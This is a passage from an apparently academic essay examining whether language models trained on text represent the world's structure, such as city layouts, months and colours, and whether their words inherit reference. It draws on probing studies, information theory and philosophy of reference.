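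*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives this difference more weight. It argues that the standard measures of information suit an observer with unlimited computing power, and proposes a measure of the structure that a limited observer can learn from data. In that sense, computation can create information, and the order of the data matters. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that no fixed computation can create information about an external mechanism, though more computation can make more of the existing information accessible. The two positions are compatible because they concern different quantities. For example, a large model might work out the distance from Rome to Tunis from thousands of sentences that depended on it slightly, though no reader could. No amount of training would reveal the distance if nothing anyone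 wrote depended on it.

Some information can survive a long chain. The telephone theorem concerns chains in which each stage depends only on the one before. *Uncharitable Summary*, a sceptical comment on the theorem, explains that uncertainty about the start never decreases along such a chain but can't grow for ever, so it eventually levels off. The commenter considers this close to a tautology. The theorem does suggest that the facts to expect after a long history of copying are those that each copyist reproduces almost perfectly, such as names and dates. But information can also level off at zero, as it does when each stage has a one in ten chance of reversing each answer.

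### Dretske's xerox principle

The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted a stricter concept of information that could explain how people come to know things. In Dretske (1983), *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true is exactly 1, given the signal and what the receiver already knows. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty.

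Dretske requires certainty mainly because of what he calls the xerox principle, which says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A photocopy of a photocopy should still show what was on the original page. Any threshold below certainty violates this principle. If the threshold were 0.9, for example, C could make B 91 per cent probable and B could make A 91 per cent probable. Both links would meet the threshold, but 0.91 × 0.91 is about 0.83, so C might not make A probable enough. With ten links at 0.95, the probability that all of them hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, if they fail independently.

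He also argues that with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that a city is large and the information that it is old without carrying the information that it is both. He adds that no threshold below 1 seems to fit the connection between information and knowledge. For example, if someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we don't know that the ball is red.

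On this definition, hardly any sentence in a training corpus carries information about the world, because people make mistakes about almost everything. Suppes made a general form of this objection in *Probability and information*, a reply to Dretske. Real particle detectors miss some particles and register others that aren't there, but it would be absurd to conclude that experiments with them convey no information. Suppes thinks that what Dretske regards as a breakdown in transitivity is only a decay of information, which we expect and allow for. This is surely right about science. For language models, it means that the xerox principle is no longer a guarantee, and whether a fact reaches the model depends on how many links there are and how reliable each one is.

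Whatever the threshold, Dretske's definition also implies that a signal can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. He therefore doesn't count false information as information. A signal must also depend on the fact in some lawful way. Much of what people write doesn't straightforwardly meet either condition, because people often write about things that are absent, past or invented.

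Writers' absence from what they describe does the least damage to the match, because lasting facts can still affect what people write about them, wherever the writers are. The chain is longer for past events, and nobody can shorten it by going back to look. A historian who gives the date of an ancient battle is usually repeating earlier historians.

With invented things, the chain goes back only as far as the inventor. In Tolkien's novels, Hobbiton is west of Rivendell, and fans have written a great deal that is consistent with this. A model could learn the layout of Middle-earth from text as well as it learns the layout of Norway, and its vectors might match the printed map very closely. The later links would preserve the layout accurately, but they would carry information only about the novels, because Hobbiton doesn't exist. There may be nothing in the geometry of the vectors that distinguishes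 this case from Norway's.

People usually know what kind of text they are reading. Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that training compresses text, keeping its statistical structure but losing the links between particular statements and the evidence for them. A model can produce what looks like a citation without connecting its claim to any evidence. Kelly's argument probably overstates the loss, since genre is itself a statistical pattern and models have little trouble telling a novel from an atlas. The loss is more serious when ten articles give the same date for a battle, because they may rest on ten independent sources or repeat a single one, and the text often doesn't show which.

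### Many describers

So far each link has been a single text, but a model learns from millions of people, whose mistakes can cancel out. Suppose that ten people each estimate the distances between a set of cities, and that each person's estimates correlate at 0.5 with the truth. Put everything on a standard scale, and each person's estimate is 0.5 times the truth plus an error with variance 1 − 0.5², or 0.75. If the errors are independent, averaging the ten estimates leaves the share of the truth unchanged and divides the variance of the error by ten. The average therefore correlates with the truth at

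0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.75/10) ≈ 0.88.

With a hundred people, it would be 0.99. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits the model to what all the writers together reveal about the world, and that can be far more than any one of them knows.

Errors that writers share don't cancel when averaged. If half the variance of each writer's error is common to all of them, the average of ten writers correlates with the truth at only 0.61 and the average of a million at 0.63, so adding writers beyond the first few hardly helps.

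Language models benefit from this effect. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on records of online chess games between people rated no higher than a set limit. The training data contained only the moves and results, not the ratings. Models trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500.

The chess models surpassed the players they learned from only at a low temperature, which makes a model pick its most probable output more often. At a temperature of 1, a model chooses moves in proportion to their probabilities, in effect imitating a player drawn at random from the training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to face each position, such a model can't do better than the best player it learned from. At a temperature near 0, the model plays the most popular move in each position,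 in effect taking a majority vote. A weak player often plays sensibly until one serious blunder, and if different players blunder differently, the vote removes the blunders. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues connect with the lower diversity of its data.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the same idea with facts. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each believed a mixture of true facts and random errors. Then they trained GPT-2 on paragraphs expressing those beliefs. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts agree on the truth, while the other 80 give many different wrong answers. If those 80 had shared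 one misconception, their answer would have easily outnumbered the true one. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often do share their mistakes. Krestnikov's models had no bias towards the truth when a single false rule produced the wrong answers.

Shared mistakes do less harm if the people who make them write less about the subject. Abreu and colleagues also simulated experts who wrote mostly about what they knew. A model trained on the writing of enough such experts could be highly accurate even when each expert knew only a small part of the network. Their analysis of the two-expert case shows that the model can outperform both experts only if the one who knows more about a question also tends to write more about it. This is plausible for tax law, but less so for famous foreign cities, which many people mention without knowing much about them.

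A model may also combine facts even when no single writer knew all of them. If one writer knows which company a person founded and another knows where that company is based, a model trained on both could work out where the founder's company is. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model biased towards simple solutions should learn to combine facts, because that is simpler than memorising every combination. Distances combine too. If one person reports that Oslo is 840 kilometres from Berlin and another reports that Berlin is 1,180 kilometres from Rome, then Oslo must be between 340 and 2,020 kilometres from Rome. With enough such reports, only one layout of the cities fits, even if nobody has ever written it down.

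Averaging can therefore make a model match the world better than any of its describers does, even though the model comes later in the chain. But the model inherits the errors its describers share, and more text from the same kinds of people won't correct them.

### From resembling to representing

Even if a model's vectors resemble the arrangement of the cities very closely, it doesn't follow that they represent the cities, because resemblance and representation have different logical properties. Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation*, used this difference against theories that reduce scientific representation to similarity or isomorphism. Everything resembles itself, and if one thing resembles another, the other resembles it. Isomorphism is also transitive. Suárez argues that representation has none of these properties in general.

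Poznic (2015), in *Representation and Similarity*, explains the argument with Suárez's example of Diego Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent X. The portrait represents the pope, but it doesn't represent itself, and the pope doesn't represent the portrait. Three centuries later, Francis Bacon painted variations on the portrait. According to Suárez, these represent Velázquez's portrait but not the pope, so a representation of a representation doesn't always represent the original subject.

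Times Higher Education's *Book of the week*, a review of a book by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, observes that an art critic may take Bacon's picture as a reworking of Velázquez, while an ordinary visitor takes it as a portrait of Innocent X. Van Fraassen holds that what a picture represents depends on how people use or take it. His view weakens the example as proof that the chain breaks, but it doesn't support the idea that resemblance alone carries representation along the chain. If the visitor is right, the picture represents the pope because of how the visitor takes it.

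Suárez's *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* gives the example of an engineer's graph of the Forth Rail Bridge. The graph represents the bridge, and the bridge is an emblem of Edinburgh, but the graph doesn't represent Edinburgh. The two links are of different kinds, since an engineer can use the graph to draw conclusions about the bridge, but nobody can work out much about Edinburgh from its emblem. A defender of inheritance could fairly ask for a chain whose links are all of one kind. Representation does pass along a chain of photocopies, since a photocopy of a map of Oslo is also a map of Oslo. Suárez's examples therefore show at most that representation sometimes fails to pass along a chain.

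The argument for inherited structure therefore can't assume that the model represents the world just because the text represents the world and the model represents the text. The model may still represent the world, but we would need a reason to think that it is more like the photocopy than like Bacon's picture. The text-only sceptic will say it is more like Bacon's picture, because next-word training rewards a model for fitting sentences, whatever the sentences are about.

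The argument carries the resemblance along the chain and turns it into representation only at the end. It still faces the objection that a street map and the streets match each other equally well. Researchers compare a model with the world by measuring correlations, angles and differences in distance, which are the same in both directions. One could reply that similarity isn't symmetric, since Poznic mentions studies in which people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea, but those studies are about human judgement rather than the measures researchers use.

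The philosopher Andreas Bartels gives a better reply in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation* (2006). He accepts that a homomorphism provides only potential representation, meaning content that could apply to various things. An intention or a causal mechanism then determines which of those things is the target. This explains how a portrait can resemble a stranger without being a picture of that stranger. It also explains misrepresentation, because a system can have one thing as its target while its content fits another better. On this proposal, a language model gets its content from the structural chain through the text and its target from the causal chain through the writers.

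Pero and Suárez (2016), in *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, object that if the mechanism determines what is represented independently of any match, the homomorphism plays no part in making something a representation. Poznic's defence of similarity suggests the reply that similarity may still be necessary even though it isn't sufficient.

These positions disagree about a model whose causal chain is intact but whose structural chain has preserved almost none of the original structure, like the invented one that correlated with the ground at 0.14. For Pero and Suárez, poor structure alone is no reason to deny that the model represents the four cities, however badly. If similarity is necessary, a model with a large enough mismatch no longer represents them at all. Poznic ties the required similarity to the purpose of the representation, so the same vectors might be close enough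 for telling Europe from Africa but much too far off for planning a flight from Rome to Tunis.

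## How much of the world's structure text carries, and where it distorts

Text contains a good deal of geographical information even when nobody wrote it to describe geography. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, recovered rough maps of the United States from three newspapers. They used latent semantic analysis, which counts the words in each paragraph and compresses the counts, to measure how similar the contexts of 50 city names were. Two cities can score as similar even if no paragraph mentions both. Multidimensional scaling then turned the similarities into layouts, which correlated with the real map at 0.53 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.28 for the New York Times and 0.43 for the Los Angeles Times. Those are poor maps, but each sample had only three to five million words.

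Colour words give a similar result. The modest match with colour coordinates described earlier comes from *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021), which compared similarity tables for the 18 colour words that people used most often to name 330 colour samples. The match was measured with Kendall's τ, the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. When the models read colour words in sentences, the best layers of two of the models, BERT and ELECTRA, scored about 0.25. This means that the model's table and the colour-coordinate table agree about which of two pairs of colours is more alike roughly five times in eight.

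A static embedding called fastText scored 0.23, nearly as much, and plain counts of neighbouring words scored up to 0.17. Much of the match came from broad groups of colours, such as violet, purple and lavender. Abdou and colleagues found no consistent agreement about the order of colours within the groups.

The best-known results concern places and dates. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the names of almost 40,000 places to Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the models' vectors. They did the same for the years in which about 37,500 historical figures died. They scored the probes on names they had held back, using

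R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that predicts the average for every item scores 0. For the largest model, the probes scored 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a model could produce such scores without having a map. Suppose its vectors only marked which country each place was in. A probe could learn from the atlas to add 62 degrees of latitude for the Norway marker and 42 for the Italy marker, which would put every place near the middle of its country. The geography would come from the probe's training on the atlas, because the model would have stored only each place's country.

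Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country left out. For each place in that country, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true position than the place itself. The share was 16 per cent, up from 7 per cent when no whole country was left out, and chance would give 50 per cent. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, since markers for larger regions could have the same effect.

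### How text statistics produce circles and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such arrangements appear at all. They begin with word2vec, a program that builds static embeddings. Write P(i) for how often word i occurs and P(i, j) for how often words i and j occur near each other. If the words had nothing to do with each other, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). The excess over that value is

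M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)],

which is close to the logarithm of P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)). Training chooses vectors so that the dot product of any two approximates their M.

How often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so January appears with February about as often as November appears with December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount barely changes how often they occur together.

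The four seasons show how this produces a circle. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. These vectors fit exactly:

| Season | Vector |
| --- | --- |
| Winter | (1, 0) |
| Spring | (0, 1) |
| Summer | (−1, 0) |
| Autumn | (0, −1) |

The dot product of winter and spring is 0, and that of winter and summer is −1. The four points lie on a circle in the order of the year, although the program's only input was a table of co-occurrences.

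If people also mention opposite seasons together to contrast them, M might be −0.8 for opposite seasons, −0.2 for neighbours and 1.2 for a season with itself. Each vector then needs a third number, 0.45 for winter and summer and −0.45 for spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

Karkada and colleagues prove the general result. For the twelve months, the vectors consist of pairs of waves,

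a(k) cos(2πkm/12) and a(k) sin(2πkm/12),

where m is the number of the month and k is how many times the wave repeats in a year. In real text the slowest wave is the strongest, so the main shape is a circle, and the faster waves add ripples. Historical years don't join up at the ends, so they form an open, rippled curve. Places form a curved sheet.

The same theory explains why probes work. A probe can add up waves of different frequencies to approximate a quantity that increases linearly, such as latitude or the date. The more waves it uses, the closer the approximation. The squared error shrinks roughly as 1/r for a timeline and as 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of vector components the probe uses.

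The proofs apply to static embeddings, but the predicted shapes also appeared in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For the 48 states of the mainland US, a formula using only the distances between the states' centres predicted the main patterns fairly well in both the static embeddings and Gemma's vectors.

The months formed a circle in the right order even when Karkada and colleagues set M to zero for every pair of months, as if months had no tendency to occur together. They describe removing all sentences that mention two months, such as "the course runs from January to March", but in the experiment they left those sentences in the text and changed M instead.

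They explain this by noting that many other words vary with the season. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Two winter months end up with similar vectors because they occur with many of the same words. The experiment changed only 144 entries in a table of 625 million, and the rest still contained the pattern. Even a small table of the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but words with no season, such as numbers, didn't help.

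In a perfectly symmetrical calendar, every month would have the same relations to the others, so those relations alone couldn't distinguish January from July. Seasonal words such as "ski" can distinguish them, but which months they are linked to depends on who is writing. In Australia the ski season is in July, so a model trained only on Australian text should link "ski" to different months than a model trained on Northern Hemisphere text.

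Other irregularities in the text distort the geometry. The curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. The vector for "May" is out of place in static embeddings because "may" is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the main shape. Gemma can correct for this using context. But Gemma also processes numbers one digit at a time, so years that share digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar vectors even without a historical connection.

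### Chords and the night sky

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries. If rearranging a family in certain ways leaves its co-occurrences unchanged, the mathematics of those rearrangements determines which shapes its vectors can form.

One example is the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's 371 chorales. Moving a piece into another key shifts all its chords by the same amount, and another operation swaps major and minor chords. A table of chord co-occurrences made perfectly symmetric under both operations accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in how often the chords occurred together. Given these symmetries, the theory predicts that the chords form two interleaved circles, in the order musicians know as the circle of fifths. The chords' actual vectors matched the prediction almost perfectly,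 with an average cosine of 0.98.

The night sky is more relevant to what descriptions preserve. Other researchers had found that language models arrange stars and constellations on a sphere when prompted about which objects are near one another in the sky. Storan and colleagues looked for the source of this sphere in text. They tested 24 old astronomy books to see whether objects close together in the sky tended to appear close together on the page. Four star-gazing guides passed, compared with about one book expected by chance. Vectors built from these guides, which total about 131,000 words, put objects near their true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 when the researchers shuffled the positions. The language model Mistral Large 2 scored 0.92. A simulation suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text like the guides would close the gap.

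A sample of Wikipedia 130 times as long as the guides showed no trace of the sky's layout, and most of its uses of the relevant words had nothing to do with the sky. Many of the astronomy books didn't reveal the layout either, since an author who organises a book around myths or famous constellations has no reason to mention neighbouring stars together. So the amount of text matters less than whether writers had a reason to order their text by the relation in question.

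The sphere is also a map of how the sky looks from Earth. Sirius and Betelgeuse appear fairly close together, but Betelgeuse is dozens of times further away. The guides give directions and leave out distances because an observer only needs to know where to look. A model that learned the sphere perfectly would still get the stars' positions in space badly wrong if it treated neighbours on the sphere as neighbours in space.

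### Static embeddings on the same places and people

If simple statistics already produce maps and timelines, a probe's success with a large model may show little about that model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this by comparing two language models with static word vectors, using the places and people that Gurnee and Tegmark had released and the same kind of probe. The simplest static method averages the vectors of the words in a name, so the vector for "New York" is the average of those for "new" and "york".

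That method can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore also used entity vectors, which belong to Wikipedia articles instead of words. A program computes each one from the words around links to the article and from the articles it links with. These are the results for items that have an entity vector:

| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Typical error (km) | R², year of death | Typical error (years) |
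| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Static entity vectors match the R² of the smaller language model, Pythia, on places and come very close to Llama-2's on years of death. But the median error on places is about 2,400 kilometres for the entity vectors, compared with about 1,200 for Pythia. R² can miss this difference because it depends on squared errors, so a few very large ones can cancel out greater precision elsewhere.

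Barenholtz then returned to the worry about countries. A predictor that uses only each place's country, and guesses the country's average position, reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. One that uses only each person's century reaches almost 1 for the year of death, because the list covers nearly 2,800 years. A high R² is therefore possible without any information about where places lie within a country or who died first within a century.

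To measure that finer knowledge, Barenholtz used a slightly larger set of places, subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and true positions, and correlated what was left. For latitude, the correlations were 0.35 for Llama-2, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe. For longitude, they were 0.23, 0.12 and 0.05. Within centuries, no model scored above 0.12. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's country improved R² for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in sorting places into the right country and people into the right century, which richer word associations could also explain.

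Another of Barenholtz's results suggests that Llama-2 has more local geography than the original probe found. Barenholtz removed from the model's vectors everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, then trained a new probe. It scored 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude at ordering places within countries. The original probe did worse because differences between countries dominate the errors it was trained to reduce. Also removing the structure the vectors still shared with GloVe lowered the scores only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2's vectors contain a moderately good arrangement of places within countries, and most of it isn't in GloVe.

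The comparison leaves several things open:

- Llama-2-7B, the largest model in it, is small and old, and bigger models may have much finer maps.
- The models differ from the static vectors in how much text they learned from, how long their vectors are and how they process context, so the scores can't show which of these produces the advantage.
- The entity vectors had help, because they came with the right article already identified and learned from Wikipedia, the source of the place names.
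- Averaging ignores word order, so static vectors may also understate what word associations can do.
- Like other probes, these can't show what a model uses.

### Beyond the known points

Barenholtz also left out whole continents when training the probes. Every set of vectors then did worse on the missing continent than guessing the average position of all the places. For Llama-2, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude.

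Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar limit in commercial embedding models. They subtracted the vectors of early texts from those of late ones to get a direction, then ranked other texts along it. The ranking ordered news well for days between the reference dates but was unreliable outside that range. They infer that the direction reflects how topics drifted over a particular period, not time in general.

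That may be right, but the failure doesn't show that a model lacks a map or a timeline. If places and dates lie along waves, as Karkada and colleagues found, a linear probe can fit them only over the range it was trained on, because a short stretch of a wave is nearly straight but a longer one bends back. A probe trained on Europe, Asia and Africa could fail on the Americas even if the model's vectors encoded every position exactly.

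Barenholtz found that names of places further east had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places further west had vectors closer to American universities such as Purdue. British rule and migration spread the spellings, which happen to line up with east and west, though longitude itself has no influence on spelling. A model that placed cities by such clues would often be right, but it would match the map only as a side effect of matching word patterns.

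Seasonal words differ in that the time of year directly affects the text: people write about skiing in winter because there is snow. The word statistics therefore follow from the same property that the circle matches. Both cases fit the claims that the geometry comes from text statistics and that those statistics come from the world. These claims are compatible, since a text-trained model can match the world only through text. More maps and circles can't settle whether a model tracks descriptions or the world unless researchers look at cases where the two differ.

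### What people leave unsaid

Text differs systematically from the world in one way because people seldom write down what everyone knows. Gordon and Van Durme call this reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. They were criticising programs that collected facts from text on the assumption that the more often people mention something, the more often it happens. "People murder" is a more common phrase than "people breathe", although breathing is far more common than murder. "Green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", because a banana's colour is worth mentioning mainly when it is unusual.

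Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, collected people's judgements of the colours of 521 common objects and compared them with the colours mentioned in text and the colours that language models predicted. The models' predictions correlated more strongly with the text than with the judgements. Models that had also learned from images matched the judgements better. This is some of the clearest evidence for the text-only reading, although it concerns models from 2021 and earlier.

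Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that language models partly correct for text's silence about ordinary things. The models' estimates for actions and properties that are common but rarely mentioned are more plausible than the frequencies in text. For example, a model can infer that people breathe from what they write about drowning or asthma. But the models also overestimated very rare events, even more than text overrepresents them.

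The bias is still visible in newer models. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) studied errors that arise when language models explain in words what a hidden representation contains. Across four models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, an increase of one standard deviation in the imbalance in training frequency was associated with between 5.7 and 9.3 times the odds of colour bias. But the imbalance was a weak predictor of which cases would be biased. It ranked a biased case above an unbiased one only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

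More text doesn't supply what all writers leave out, just as averaging over describers doesn't remove an error they all make. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, show this for captions. People seldom mention where objects are in relation to one another, how many there are, what is absent or what happened before. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1 per cent of the captions in a collection of two billion from the web describe spatial relations. Yet people can put such things into words when asked. When the researchers gave people 100 pictures and standard instructions, 2 per cent of captions mentioned something absent, compared with 52 per cent when the instructions asked for it.

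Models trained on web captions did little better than chance at choosing between phrases such as "left of" and "under", and larger models and more captions made no difference. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help, which suggests that speakers of many languages leave out the same things. The best proprietary models did far better. OpenAI's o1 got 98 per cent of the spatial questions right, but only 65 per cent of the questions about what was absent. These models date from 2024, and their makers haven't published the training data. The improvement could come from captions that people wrote specially to include such details, which would still be a change in what describers report.

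### Fame and mistaken beliefs

People also write far more about some things than others, so famous cities may get more mentions than capitals. How much this distorts a model depends on how it uses the counts. Suppose a body of text mentions Sydney ten times as often as Canberra, both overall and near "Australia". The measure M divides by how common each word is, so it is the same for both cities, and a static embedding would put them equally close to "Australia". A model that predicts the next word makes no such correction, and should favour Sydney after "a city in Australia called". The experiment that Williams proposed, which compares a model's fit to real capitals with its fit to word associations, would therefore need to measure the associations the model has learned, not just count mentions.

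A place name's vector can also reflect how people use the name more than where the place is. When Feuerstein and colleagues used such vectors to rank famous places by latitude and longitude, the rankings correlated with the true values at 0.80 and 0.94, and Stonehenge and Machu Picchu came out close to their real positions. The Statue of Liberty, however, came out far from New York. They suggest that its many replicas around the world or the ordinary words "statue" and "liberty" may be responsible.

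A harder test would use places whose locations most people get wrong. Reno, Nevada, is further west than San Diego, but Louwerse and Zwaan describe studies in which people misjudged this. People seem to reason from the fact that Nevada is east of California. Barenholtz found the same coarse sorting by region in models, so such sorting alone can't show that a system knows nothing about geography.

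Louwerse and Zwaan also cite research by Friedman, Kerkman and Brown, who found that people tend to place European cities south of American cities at similar latitudes. Rome and Chicago, for example, are both at about 42 degrees north, but Rome has much milder winters. A model that inferred latitude from descriptions of the weather, or from what most people assume, would put Rome well south of Chicago, while one that gave more weight to atlases and encyclopaedias would put them at about the same latitude.

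An ordinary probe would be a poor test of whether a model places European cities too far south, because a probe trained on some of those cities would learn to correct the error and predict Rome's latitude correctly. It would be better to ask the model to compare Rome's latitude with an American city's, or to train the probe only on American cities and see where it puts Rome. A correct answer would still come from text, since somebody measured the latitudes and wrote them down, but it would show that the model can follow accurate descriptions when they conflict with more common ones.

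## Whether a model can inherit reference without intending to

On the causal view, a model's word "Rome" would still refer to Rome even if the model placed the city too far south, because the word gets its reference from the people who wrote the training text. But those people learned names from others and intended to keep using them for the same things, which a model may be unable to do. Critics also doubt that a word's history singles out one thing, or that the model's vectors represent whatever it does single out.

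### The intention to keep a name's reference

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) uses Kripke's intention requirement to argue against Mandelkern and Linzen. Ostertag calls the view that drops this requirement "naive externalism" and points out that Kripke never held it. Ostertag accepts that models' words would refer if models could have the right intentions, or if people don't need such intentions either, but doubts that either condition holds.

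Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't have them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a baseball bat. Everyone else can see this, so they naturally think she means the baseball bat. Yet what she said still seems false, which suggests that her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. Any string of sounds could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker must somehow adopt one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English.

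The extension is less convincing than the example. Sita's intention determines which of its two established meanings "bat" has, but it doesn't follow that a word with only one established meaning needs an intention to give it that meaning.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply to the intention requirement by distinguishing thick intentions from thin ones. A thick intention is to refer to whatever fits one's main beliefs about the thing. Reference doesn't depend on this, since Luke refers to Peano even though his beliefs about Peano fit Gödel. A thin intention is to use a word for whatever its history in the community has made it stand for. Few people think about speech communities, so this intention must be largely implicit, as it is in a small child. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have a thin intention, but note that people readily say a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup.

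Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intentions can be implicit, but object that a general intention to follow the community wouldn't determine which of the two kinds of bat a speaker means. On their account, Sita has a concept for each kind, and her implicit intention consists in one of these concepts explaining why she said "bat".

A model may come closer to meeting this condition than they allow. They argue that it can't, because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means the mammal or the sports equipment. But only the token's initial vector is the same in both cases. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on BERT in which the contextual vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its senses. A model could therefore have a different state for each sense of "bat", and either state could explain why it produced the word.

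Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a network of the same design can process proteins or brain scans, so it cannot detect that its tokens are words. But people can see even though a nerve cell cannot detect whether its signals began in the eye or the ear. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's remaining point is better: even two separate vectors could be interpreted in many ways. But so could Sita's two concepts, and something must make one of those about mammals too.

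### Whether design can replace intention

Koch argues that training can take the place of an intention. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, a reply to Koch, the philosopher Mitchell Green agrees that models' words refer but rejects Koch's claim that models use words "in just the same way" as their training texts. Models learn from statistics, which is probably not how people learn. They also can't look at a beach ball and call it red, and perhaps can't apologise or warn.

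Green also objects to a weak version of Kripke's requirement that Koch considers, on which a speaker need only lack an intention to use the name differently. Someone who said she had no intention of referring to anyone by "Barack Obama" would meet that condition, but we would doubt that she had referred to him.

Green's alternative draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words as part of a language, with or without understanding them. A person who doesn't know Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka", treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb, and the sentence still means that the dog barks. Dust that settled on a worktop in the shape of the same letters would not form words, because grammar had no influence on how it fell. Grammar does influence what a language model produces, so Green concludes that its words have their usual meanings. This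 covers words such as "not" and "every", which nobody introduced by pointing at something.

Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that "the same way" concerns which uses a model continues, not how it continues them. A person who couldn't apologise could still use names. Koch then argues that phatic acts need intentions too, since Austin described them as uttering words "as belonging to" a language. For example, someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" hasn't said the word "go".

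Koch also argues that good grammar can't connect a name with its bearer. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone happens to have it, Koch hasn't referred to that person. This is a more serious problem for Green than the cough, which Green can exclude because grammar had no part in producing it. To exclude the invented name, Green would have to add something about the name's history, which would bring the account much closer to Koch's.

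Koch still has to explain why training preserves a name's reference. A person who picks up a name intends to use it for the same object as before, whereas training leads a model to use it in the same contexts. The contexts in which people write "Oslo" depend on Oslo, so a model that keeps to them will usually say the sorts of things people say about the city. Koch counts this as continuing the practice of using the name, but a sceptic can say that it continues only the visible part of that practice.

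### What the designers intended

Samuel Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model joins the chains of communication in its training text. Training uses the text only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books say. In his view, the outputs can still be true or false because the designers intended the system to produce true and relevant sentences, and succeeded. Similarly, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" has no intentions, but its display is true if the temperature is 70.3 F.

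Wheeler supports the account of training partly by quoting ChatGPT's explanation of how it works. This is weak evidence, because the explanation largely repeats what people have published about such systems. The comparison with counting is also misleading, because a count of "and" discards nearly everything about how a writer used the word, while next-word training keeps enough for a model to continue the text.

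Another difference is that the thermostat's designers connected it to temperature in particular, whereas a language model's designers have never heard of most of the people and villages it can name. They can only intend something general, such as that the model use names as people do, so the writers' uses must determine what each name refers to. This brings back the chain that Wheeler wanted to avoid.

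Wheeler also suggests that a model treats names as very detailed descriptions. Kripke's objection to the description theory would then apply, because the description attached to "Gödel" might fit Schmidt better.

### Water and oxygen

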